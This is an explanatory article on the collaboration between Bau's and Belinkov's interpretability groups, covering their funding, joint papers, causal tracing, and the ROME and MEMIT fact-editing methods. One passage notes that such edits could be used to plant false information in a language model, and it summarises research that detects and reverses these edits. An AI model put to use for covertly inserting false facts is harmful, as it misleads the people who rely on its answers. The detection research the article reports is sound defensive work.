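# The research partnership between David Bau's lab at Northeastern and Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion

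## The two groups, the people and money they share, and their common method

David Bau's lab at Northeastern University in Boston and Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, both study how neural networks arrive at their answers, a field called interpretability. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so no programmer writes the rules the network follows. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but working out what the weights do together is hard. The two groups work on this problem mostly in large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word.

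In *Publications*, Bau lists eleven papers co-authored with Belinkov, the first from 2022. Ten have appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, and the eleventh, a 2026 preprint on protein folding models, is under review. Belinkov's page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Yonatan Belinkov*, lists eleven conference papers for 2025, three of them with Bau.

### What each group brought

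Bau came to the subject fairly late, from computer vision. His CV lists about two decades in the software industry, including work on Google's image search, before a PhD at MIT from 2015 to 2021 under the vision researcher Antonio Torralba. He then spent a year as a postdoc at Harvard and started at Northeastern in 2022.

Two papers from 2020 show the style of work that Bau brought to the partnership. In the first, Bau and colleagues altered individual units (artificial neurons) inside image classifiers and image generators to see how the output changed. The main result for classifiers, according to Bau's home page, is that a small set of neurons accounts for much of the network's accuracy on any one class of image. The second paper, *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, edited weights instead of units. It treated a layer of an image generator as an associative memory, which returns a particular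 output vector (the value) for a given input vector (the key). Changing one of the generator's rules then means writing a new key and value into that memory, with no further training.

Belinkov's background is in language. Belinkov's home page lists degrees in mathematics and Arabic studies from Tel Aviv University, with a master's thesis on an Arabic dialect, and a PhD from MIT on the internal representations of translation and speech recognition systems. After a postdoc at Harvard, Belinkov joined the Technion in October 2020.

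The main tool of that early work was the probing classifier. A researcher records the vectors inside a network, then trains a small separate classifier on them to predict a property such as a word's grammatical form. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the network may never use it. Belinkov described this and other shortcomings in a 2021 review of the technique.

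Interventions avoid this problem by changing something inside the network and testing how its behavior changes. In 2020 Jesse Vig, Belinkov and five co-authors brought one such method, causal mediation analysis, to language models. They measured how much of a prompt's effect on a model's gendered predictions passes through individual neurons, and identified neurons that contribute to gender bias.

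The first joint paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), drew on both lines of work. It is usually called ROME, after its editing method. Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the places where a language model recalls a fact, then changed the fact by editing weights. They cite Vig and colleagues for the first step. They base the edit on Bau's 2020 work on associative memory, but derive a direct formula where that work had needed a numerical search.

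### From a January course to a joint award

The earliest dated link between Bau and Belinkov is a short course at MIT in January 2020, when Bau was a doctoral student there and Belinkov held postdoctoral posts at Harvard and MIT. They organized it with Julius Adebayo and others. The course page, MIT CSAIL's *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* (2020), lists seven sessions between 17 and 30 January and a limit of thirty students. On 22 January, Bau and Belinkov jointly taught a session on what a network's internal representations contain. It had one lab on dissecting image generators, drawn from Bau's research, and one on probing in language processing, drawn from Belinkov's.

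ROME followed in 2022. The Technion's *Open Philanthropy Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov*, dated 19 January 2023, announced joint funding for "An Initiative for the Interpretable Control of Artificial Intelligence". Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organization with a program on risks from advanced AI. According to the Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov*, Belinkov won the grant together with Bau, and it supports both research teams. The announcement describes tools for mapping, evaluating and controlling how language models process knowledge, but does not state the size of the grant.

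More recently, Belinkov spent a sabbatical in the Boston area, where Northeastern is. Lang (2025) announced in *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars* that Belinkov would spend the 2025–26 academic year at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. The Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026) still describes Belinkov as "currently on sabbatical" there. The planned year is now over, and Belinkov's page was inviting graduate students to apply to the Technion for 2026–27, so a return to Haifa is likely. Neither page confirms the return or connects the stay with Bau's lab.

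### The money

Open Philanthropy's records are easier to follow for Northeastern than for the Technion. It recommended $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting language models. That grant very probably dates from November 2022, because its entry mentions earlier support from April 2022 and later entries mention support from November 2022. *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records a grant of $116,072 in September 2023 for a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks in Bau's lab. A 2024 grant provided $1,095,017 over two years. The three grants total about $1.77 million.

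Neither side's page connects the first of these to the joint award. It could be Northeastern's part of that award, since the Technion's announcement came about two months later, but the Northeastern entries mention Bau and not Belinkov, the Technion or the Initiative.

The April 2022 support was part of a larger funding round. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives a total of $16,604,737 and lists Bau and Belinkov as separate recipients, without individual amounts. Open Philanthropy's earlier version of the page (2022) gives a total of $14,459,002 and includes Bau but not Belinkov. Several other names also changed between the versions, so Belinkov's share cannot be calculated from the difference between the totals.

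The papers' acknowledgements are the best evidence that this money paid for joint work. Meng and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for one "AI Alignment grant" that supported Meng, Bau and Belinkov, but do not link the grant to the Initiative. The US defense research agency DARPA also supported Meng and Bau, and the Israel Science Foundation and an Azrieli Foundation fellowship also supported Belinkov. Bau also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers inspect and alter the internals of very large models remotely. The US National Science Foundation funds it with $9 million, which is separate from the partnership's funding.

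### Who does what

The Technion's announcement sets out shared aims but assigns no tasks to either team, and Bau's home page describes the joint projects without dividing the credit. The remaining evidence of who did what is the papers and what is known about the positions their authors held. The years below are the publication years in Bau's list, though several papers circulated as preprints a year or more earlier.

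| Year | Paper | First author and affiliation | Last author | Known Technion students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT (ROME) | Kevin Meng, MIT (equal contribution with Bau) | Belinkov | None |
| 2023 | Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer (MEMIT) | Kevin Meng, MIT and Northeastern | Bau | None |
| 2024 | Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models | Rohit Gandikota, Northeastern | Bau | Hadas Orgad |
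| 2024 | Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models | Evan Hernandez, affiliation not in Bau's list or CV | Bau | Tal Haklay |
| 2024 | Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms | Nikhil Prakash, PhD student of Bau | Bau | Tal Haklay |
| 2025 | Sparse Feature Circuits | Samuel Marks, postdoc with Bau | Aaron Mueller | None |
| 2025 | Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery | Tal Haklay, Technion | Belinkov | Haklay, Orgad |
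| 2025 | MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | Aaron Mueller, joint postdoc, later Boston University | Belinkov | Haklay, Orgad, perhaps others |
| 2026 | The Quest for the Right Mediator | Aaron Mueller, joint postdoc, later Boston University | Belinkov | None |
| 2026 | Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs | Nikhil Prakash, PhD student of Bau | Atticus Geiger | None |
| 2026 | Two Stages of Folding (preprint) | Kevin Lu, PhD student of Bau | Chris Wendler | None |

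Nine of the eleven papers have a first author whom Bau's CV lists as a student, undergraduate researcher or postdoc. Only one has a Technion student as first author. Bau and Belinkov are each last author on four.

Some of the division of labor is on record. A note in ROME lists Meng and Bau as equal contributors, and both are corresponding authors on that paper and its successor. The successor, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), extends the editing to thousands of facts. Belinkov is its only author from outside MIT and Northeastern. Bau's lab hosts the code for both papers.

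A third paper, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), draws on ideas from both groups. It describes a way to edit image generators to remove or change concepts. Its formula generalizes those of two earlier methods, MEMIT and TIME. Orgad had developed TIME at the Technion with Bahjat Kawar and Belinkov. The acknowledgements list each group's funding separately, and Open Philanthropy supported both.

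Anything beyond this is inference from author order. Computer scientists usually list the person who did most of the work first and the senior supervisor last. That order suggests that Northeastern has done most of the hands-on work. It also suggests that Bau has tended to supervise studies of particular model behaviors and Belinkov the papers about methods, since Belinkov is last on the survey, the benchmark and the paper on finding circuits by position. But the convention is loose. ROME lists Belinkov last, even though Bau contributed as much as the first author.

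After a PhD at Johns Hopkins, Aaron Mueller held a Zuckerman postdoctoral fellowship and worked with both Belinkov and Bau, so Mueller does not belong to only one of the two groups. Mueller is an author of five of the eleven joint papers, including two as first author and one as last author. Boston University now lists Mueller as an assistant professor of computer science.

Mueller also wrote papers with each group separately. Those with Belinkov but not Bau include *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, on how language models do arithmetic, and two 2025 papers that use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into more readable parts. With Bau but not Belinkov, Mueller worked on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the software behind the National Deep Inference Fabric, and a 2026 study of how models learn from examples in a prompt. The shared postdoc thus worked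 in both groups, and the partnership's later papers depend heavily on that position.

The two recurring names on the Technion side are Haklay, a PhD student of Belinkov's who appears on four joint papers, and Orgad, who appears on three. Orgad completed a PhD under Belinkov at the Technion before moving to Harvard on a research fellowship (John 2025, *Announcing 2025 Kempner Institute Research Fellows*). Orgad and Bau have since co-authored *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 report from Bau's lab with many authors but not Belinkov. The count of Technion students on the benchmark paper may be too low. Dana Arad, Yaniv Nikankin, Anja Reusch and Martin Tutek are also authors of that paper, and all four often publish with Belinkov and without Bau. This suggests that they hold posts at the Technion, but Belinkov also has many co-authors elsewhere.

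### Inside a transformer

Most of the joint papers study transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Every layer updates each hidden state by adding two terms to it:

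new hidden state = old hidden state + attention term + MLP term

The attention term comes from a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (or feed-forward) layer processes each token separately, so information can move between tokens only through attention. The model computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

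Meng and colleagues use the example prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The model's answer is read from the position of "downtown", but it depends on the name "Space Needle", which appears several tokens earlier. The model computes a hidden state for each token at each layer, and somewhere in these states it has to connect the name to the city and carry the result to the position of "downtown".

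### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen internal component, the mediator. In 2001, Judea Pearl gave the underlying definitions for causal systems in general. In a neural network, the mediator can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a direction in the space of hidden states. The method suits neural networks unusually well because a researcher can set any internal value and run the same input again.

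ROME's version takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt as it stands. The researcher records every hidden state and the probability of the right answer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The model loses most of its grip on what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
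3. In the restored, or patched, run, the noise stays in place, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state with the value recorded in the clean run. All later computation then proceeds without further interference.

If P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer in each run, two differences follow:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

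The total effect is how much the noise damages the output, and the indirect effect is how much of that damage is repaired by restoring a single hidden state to its clean value. More generally, an indirect effect is the change in output when only the mediator is set to the value it has on another input.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.30 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run. Restoring one hidden state raises the probability to 0.20. The total effect is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, and the indirect effect of that hidden state is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Restoring this one cell of the grid therefore recovers 60 percent of the probability lost to the noise.

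Such shares do not add up to 100 percent across the grid, because each hidden state is the previous layer's state plus two terms. The cell one layer higher therefore contains most of the same information, and restoring it may also recover 0.15. Researchers repeat the third run for every cell and average the indirect effects over many prompts to map where the decisive information is at each stage. They can also calculate a direct effect, the part that reaches the output without passing through the mediator, but Meng and colleagues found it noisy and uninformative, as Vig and colleagues had earlier.

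The third run uses activation patching, which means running a model while replacing one internal value with the value from a different run. Instead of adding noise to produce the second run, a researcher can use two ordinary prompts, one about the Space Needle and one about the Eiffel Tower, and check whether a value from the Eiffel Tower run pushes the Space Needle answer toward Paris. In a later joint paper on how models keep track of entities, the values come from a copy of the model that has been trained further.

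A variation tests which paths carry the effect. The researcher restores a hidden state as before but holds the MLP layers' output at that token to its corrupted values. If most of the indirect effect disappears, the restored state was acting through those MLP layers. Repeating the test with the attention terms held fixed instead shows whether the effect also passes through attention.

A large indirect effect is good evidence that the model uses information carried by a hidden state, and stronger evidence than a probing classifier can provide. The effect depends partly on how the researcher damages the input, although Meng and colleagues report similar maps under different noise settings. A hidden state may only be passing along information from an earlier layer, so a map of indirect effects cannot by itself show which weights store a fact. Meng and colleagues proposed their answer as a hypothesis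 and tested it by changing the weights.

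## Finding and changing stored facts: ROME and MEMIT

Causal mediation analysis had suggested where a model recalls facts, and Meng and colleagues used ROME's edit to test this. If changing one matrix changes a fact however it is worded, and leaves other facts unchanged, the matrix probably stores such facts.

### Where recall happens

Meng and colleagues call their three-run procedure causal tracing. The noise on the subject's name can reduce the probability of the answer to almost zero. When Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced a prompt about the Space Needle in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

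Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state recovered up to 8.7 points, nearly half the loss, with the peak at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name (the "le" of "Needle"). States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also have large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

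At the last subject token, restoring the MLP layers' contributions recovers up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovers only 1.6. In the path test described earlier, when the MLP layers are held at their corrupted values, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helps, but restoring one in the higher layers works about as well as before. Holding attention fixed does not produce this pattern. Recall therefore depends on computation in the MLP layers between the lowest and higher layers.

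From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the network receive a vector that identifies the subject and add properties the model has memorized about it. Attention in the higher layers would then copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold a given fact equally well, which matters for the later dispute.

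### Writing a new fact into a matrix

An MLP layer contains two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. ROME changes only the second matrix, W. It treats W's input vector as a key k, which identifies the subject, and its output vector as a value v, which carries the subject's properties, so that Wk ≈ v. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) had treated a layer of an image generator in the same way. A matrix used this way can store more key-value pairs than its keys have dimensions if it only has to return the values approximately.

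Suppose the editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. Choose the key. The editor runs the model on the subject's name after 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens each. The average of the vectors that enter W at the last subject token is the key, k\*.
2. Optimize the value. A numerical search looks for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays what it was. No weights change yet.
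3. Insert the pair. The editor replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values, and let C = KKᵀ. If training has made W the best least-squares fit to these pairs, then WC = VKᵀ. The new matrix should minimize the squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² under the condition Ŵk\* = v\*. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for that condition, the minimum satisfies ŴC − VKᵀ = Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the equation for W leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

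Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the desired value and the value the old matrix returns. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives Rank-One Model Editing its name. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is small when k has little in common with k\*. Nobody can list every key from the model's training, but the formula needs only C, which can be estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text.

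### The CounterFact test

To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records. Each record contains a false statement to be written into the model, chosen because the model initially gives it a low probability. Earlier tests had often used changes that the model already rated as fairly likely. The three main scores are efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score repeats that comparison on reworded prompts. The neighborhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remains more probable than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it sharply.

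The comparison used 7,500 records and GPT-2 XL. MEND, one of the rival methods, trains a second network to predict the weight changes.

| Method | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
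| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method in the table gets the edited prompt right, but the methods other than ROME either fail when the prompt is reworded or give the new answer for other subjects too. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine and placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After the same edit with MEND, the model placed Millikan in medicine as well.

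Fifteen volunteers also compared text generated after ROME edits with text generated after constrained fine-tuning, for 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic fluency score, which mainly detects repetition, was almost the same for both methods, so ROME did some damage to fluency that the score didn't detect.

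The edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" does not change how it completes the reverse statement, which starts from Seattle. Meng and colleagues presented ROME, which edits one fact at a time, as a tool for studying how models store facts, and left large-scale updating to its successor, MEMIT.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

A user who wants 10,000 changes could run ROME 10,000 times. On GPT-J this works up to about 10 facts and degrades from 32, as Meng and colleagues found when they developed MEMIT. Their method drops the demand that the matrix return each new value exactly. It looks for the least-squares fit to old and new pairs together, which gives the update

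Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds all the new keys, and R holds the old matrix's errors on them. C₀ corresponds to C in ROME, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly the update protects old memories.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several MLP layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing pointed to. For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. The edit to layer 3 then closes a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and that target, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after editing each layer because each change alters the input to later layers.

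After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 overall, compared with 67.6 for fine-tuning and 50.3 for ROME. ROME's three component scores were all between 50.2 and 50.4, about what a model would get from guessing between the old and new answers, so the repeated edits had probably destroyed the model's knowledge of these facts. Fine-tuning changed the facts but made the model's text extremely repetitive. MEMIT kept the fluency score near its original level, though the neighborhood score fell from 83.5 to 73.7. MEMIT also scored 82.0 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. For edits to only a few facts, ROME still generalized better to rewordings, probably because it enforces each new key-value pair exactly.

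### The same algebra in image generators

Text-to-image diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The prompt guides this process through cross-attention layers, where two matrices convert the text vectors into a form that the image-generating part of the model can use. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, a method that edits these matrices with a closed-form formula. Given a prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a more specific one such as "a pack of blue roses", TIME changes the matrices so that the first prompt produces nearly the same output as the second. It alters 2.2 percent of the diffusion model's weights in under half a second.

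In tests on 104 such pairs, the edited model showed the desired attribute in 88.1 percent of images generated from the original prompt and 69.0 percent of those from related prompts. For prompts that the edit should not affect, the share of correct images fell from 90.1 to 68.3 percent. TIME penalizes all changes to a matrix equally, so it does not protect any particular neighboring concept.

Unified Concept Editing, the joint paper, adds that protection. The user supplies a set E of concepts to change and a set P of concepts to keep. If c is the text vector of a concept, v\* the output wanted for it and W₀ the old matrix, Gandikota and colleagues choose the new matrix W that minimizes

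Σ over E of ‖Wc − v\*‖² + Σ over P of ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

This is again a least-squares problem with an exact solution. To erase an artist's style, the user sets v\* to the old output for "art". To suppress nudity, the user sets it to the output for an empty prompt. To reduce bias, the method adjusts the output for a profession toward attributes such as "female", checks the resulting images, and repeats until they show the desired proportions.

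Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists at once from Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, with little loss of general image quality. Quality collapsed when they erased 500. They also measured how far the gender ratio for each of 35 professions was from an even split, as a fraction of the desired share. The average was 0.67 before editing, 0.44 after TIME and 0.22 after their own method. Biases still return when words are combined. The model drew "person" as male half the time, but "successful person" as male 88 percent of the time. The method is still used as a point of comparison, for instance in *PIU* (2026), a paper on making image generators forget particular people's faces.

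### Does tracing show where to edit?

Part of ROME's evidence for its hypothesis was that tracing and editing results roughly matched on average. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where tracing effects also peaked, and carried over to rewordings best at layer 18, fairly close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Hase and colleagues asked whether the match also holds for individual facts. If it does, a fact whose tracing effect peaks at layer 5 should be easiest to change at layer 5, and one that peaks at layer 17 should be easiest to change at layer 17.

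They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. They measured success as the gain in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest gain possible. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. Many of the facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits worked.

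A ceiling effect may explain part of this. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same when they used paraphrase and neighborhood scores, edited by fine-tuning, or tested GPT-2 XL. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained, even in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise.

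The result undermines the use of tracing to choose which layer to edit. It casts less doubt on tracing's broader findings, since Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the last subject token. Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so, which is close to the conjecture in the ROME paper. On either account, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not whether the original fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions, but do not say whether the two agreed.

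Wang and Veitch (2025) later strengthened the objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit to a model's internal vectors at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could change behavior as effectively as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the behavior resides at the edited location.

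The location has held up better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same site, early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, in language models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Edits there fail more often as the new answer gets longer, unless the search for the new value also covers partly filled-in answers.

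### One edit after another

MEMIT's score of 85.8 comes from inserting 10,000 facts in a single batch. In practice, new facts arrive over time, so an editing method has to change a model it has already edited. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested this by editing GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time.

With ROME, new edits worked at first, but the model gradually lost earlier edits and facts about neighboring subjects. After somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, it collapsed. It lost nearly all the earlier edits, new edits stopped working, and it could no longer do ordinary language tasks. With MEMIT, the model lost about a third as many facts and began to collapse later, after about 1,400 edits in one GPT-J run.

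Accumulated damage from earlier edits only partly explains ROME's collapse. Gupta and colleagues applied each edit that had triggered a collapse to a fresh model, and that edit alone was enough to disable the model. These edits changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as a normal edit. MEMIT produced no such edits, possibly because it divides each change among several layers.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a few types of proposed repair over 10,000 single edits. The simplest type trims each update after computing it, for example by setting its small entries to zero, but this delays collapse by only a few hundred edits. AlphaEdit and similar methods add the keys of past edits to the memories they protect, and usually last for thousands of edits. In one test on Llama 3, however, both AlphaEdit and plain MEMIT had failed after 2,000.

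Liu and colleagues propose an update that gives the same matrix at every step as applying all the edits so far in one batch. It computes each new key and value with the original weights and keeps a running sum over all the keys. Under their assumptions, the weights grow in the worst case linearly with the number of edits for plain MEMIT and logarithmically for methods like AlphaEdit, while their growth under the new update is bounded by a constant. The update matches a single batch exactly only if the edited layers have independent targets, which is not true of MEMIT because a change in layer 3 alters the input of layer 4.

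This update largely prevents collapse without making the edits precise. After 10,000 steps, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, still gave the new answer for 91.3 percent of CounterFact edits, and its scores on general language tests had barely changed. But it gave the new answer for only 49.0 percent of reworded prompts, and kept its original output on just 8.8 percent of prompts that the edits should not have affected. Both figures were already low after the first 1,000 edits, at 54.4 and 11.3 percent.

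### Knowledge editing in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from older models and count an edit as successful when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. *ALOE* (2026) requires an exact match and applies streams of up to 1,301 edits. On two Llama models, ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost almost all their efficacy on CounterFact. ALOE's method kept efficacy at 95.5 percent or more on every model and benchmark tested.

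Newer tests also check whether an edit has the consequences it should. If an edit names a new president, for example, the model should give that person's birthplace when asked where the president was born. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists two benchmarks that test this, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, and a third, QAEdit, which shows that success can fall when people ask natural questions and the model answers freely. Gupta and colleagues had already found a similar weakness. About 70 percent of the facts they edited in question form did not appear when the model had to complete a sentence instead. CounterFact's format has also spread to other subjects. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) uses it for more than 1,200 edits to moral judgments, such as making a model call cheating on an exam creative instead of dishonest.

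Because these edits take little computation, they also allow someone to plant false information in a model and pass it on, a danger the ROME paper raised. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used ROME's rank-one update to detect and undo its edits. The update is so strong that it stands out among the largest components of the edited matrix. After training part of the model on examples of edited matrices, they could identify the inserted answer with up to 99 percent accuracy, without knowing the prompt. Removing the largest components restored the original answer for up to 94 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL, about 80 percent in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 percent in Qwen2.5, where the edit is less cleanly separated from the rest of the matrix.

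## Tracing how models use relations, entities and beliefs

A ROME edit can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, but it does not explain how the model gets from the name "Space Needle" to a city. Four later joint papers trace this kind of computation, three in language models and one in models that predict how proteins fold.

### Relations as linear maps

To continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", the model has to transform the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name into the hidden state at the end of the prompt, through many layers of attention and MLPs. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* whether a single linear map could replace all of this computation whenever the relation is "plays the instrument".

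Let s be the subject's hidden state, o the final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, and F the model's own computation, so that o = F(s). Hernandez and colleagues take the derivative of F at one subject, s₀. Since s and o are vectors, the derivative is a matrix W, called the Jacobian. Its entries record how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Close to s₀,

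F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

If the vectors were single numbers, this would be the tangent line to a curve. Computing the map takes one prompt and no training, though in practice they average W and b over eight subjects. A tangent line is only guaranteed to be accurate near the point where it touches the curve, so they test whether a map computed from eight musicians also turns the hidden state of a ninth, such as Carol Jantsch, into "tuba".

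The averaged slope turns out to be too shallow. Between two athletes, the model's output for "plays the sport of" changes about 2.5 times as much as W predicts. Hernandez and colleagues correct for this by multiplying W by a constant β, which gives the linear relational embedding, or LRE:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

For GPT-J they set β to 2.25. This raises the average agreement between the map and the model from 43 to 59 percent.

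They tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. Most of the relations are factual, and the rest concern common sense, grammar and social bias, such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation. They used only facts that the model gets right. Agreement is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same next token. They call this faithfulness, but it differs from the faithfulness of a circuit.

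| Relation (GPT-J) | Distinct answers | Agreement with the model | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

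Hernandez and colleagues report a robust linear map for 48 percent of the relations, which is roughly the share that reach 60 percent agreement in their scores for GPT-J. The clearest failure is the relation from companies to chief executives, where no linear method they tried got above 6 percent, although GPT-J correctly named the heads of 69 companies. They suggest there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at any one layer. The map from first names to gender reaches 80 percent, but a high score is easier to reach with only two possible answers.

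Agreement alone does not show that the model uses the information that the map reads, so they also ran the map backward. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they take the output state o′ of a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and calculate the change in the subject's hidden state that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They keep only the larger components of W when inverting it, because the smallest ones would fill the result with noise. They then add Δs to the hidden state of "Miles Davis" and let the model continue. On average, the new answer became the model's top prediction in 81 percent of cases. The success rate by layer closely followed that of inserting Cat Stevens's hidden state directly. These results are a best case, because they chose the layer and the number of components separately for each relation to make the edits work. The edits often succeed even where the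 map predicts poorly. For the relation from cities to countries, agreement is 44 percent and edit success is 89 percent.

Hernandez and colleagues also use the map to read information from hidden states, a method they call the attribute lens. They apply the LRE for one relation to any hidden state and convert the result into a word. For the name of Bill Bradley, a US senator and former basketball player, the lens for one relation gives his sport and the lens for another gives his university.

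They used the lens on prompts designed to elicit a false answer, such as one that states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then starts the sentence again. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer for 2 percent of 11,891 such prompts. The lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54 percent of cases and in the top three in 71 percent. When the prompt instead stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it, the model's top prediction was correct 3 percent of the time and the lens's 63 percent. The hidden state of "England" thus often still contains "London" when the model outputs "Oslo". The lens can show this only for relations that have a usable linear map.

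### Why some relations are linear

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and found the same spread. Agreement was 87.5 percent for capitals and 7.5 percent for fathers.

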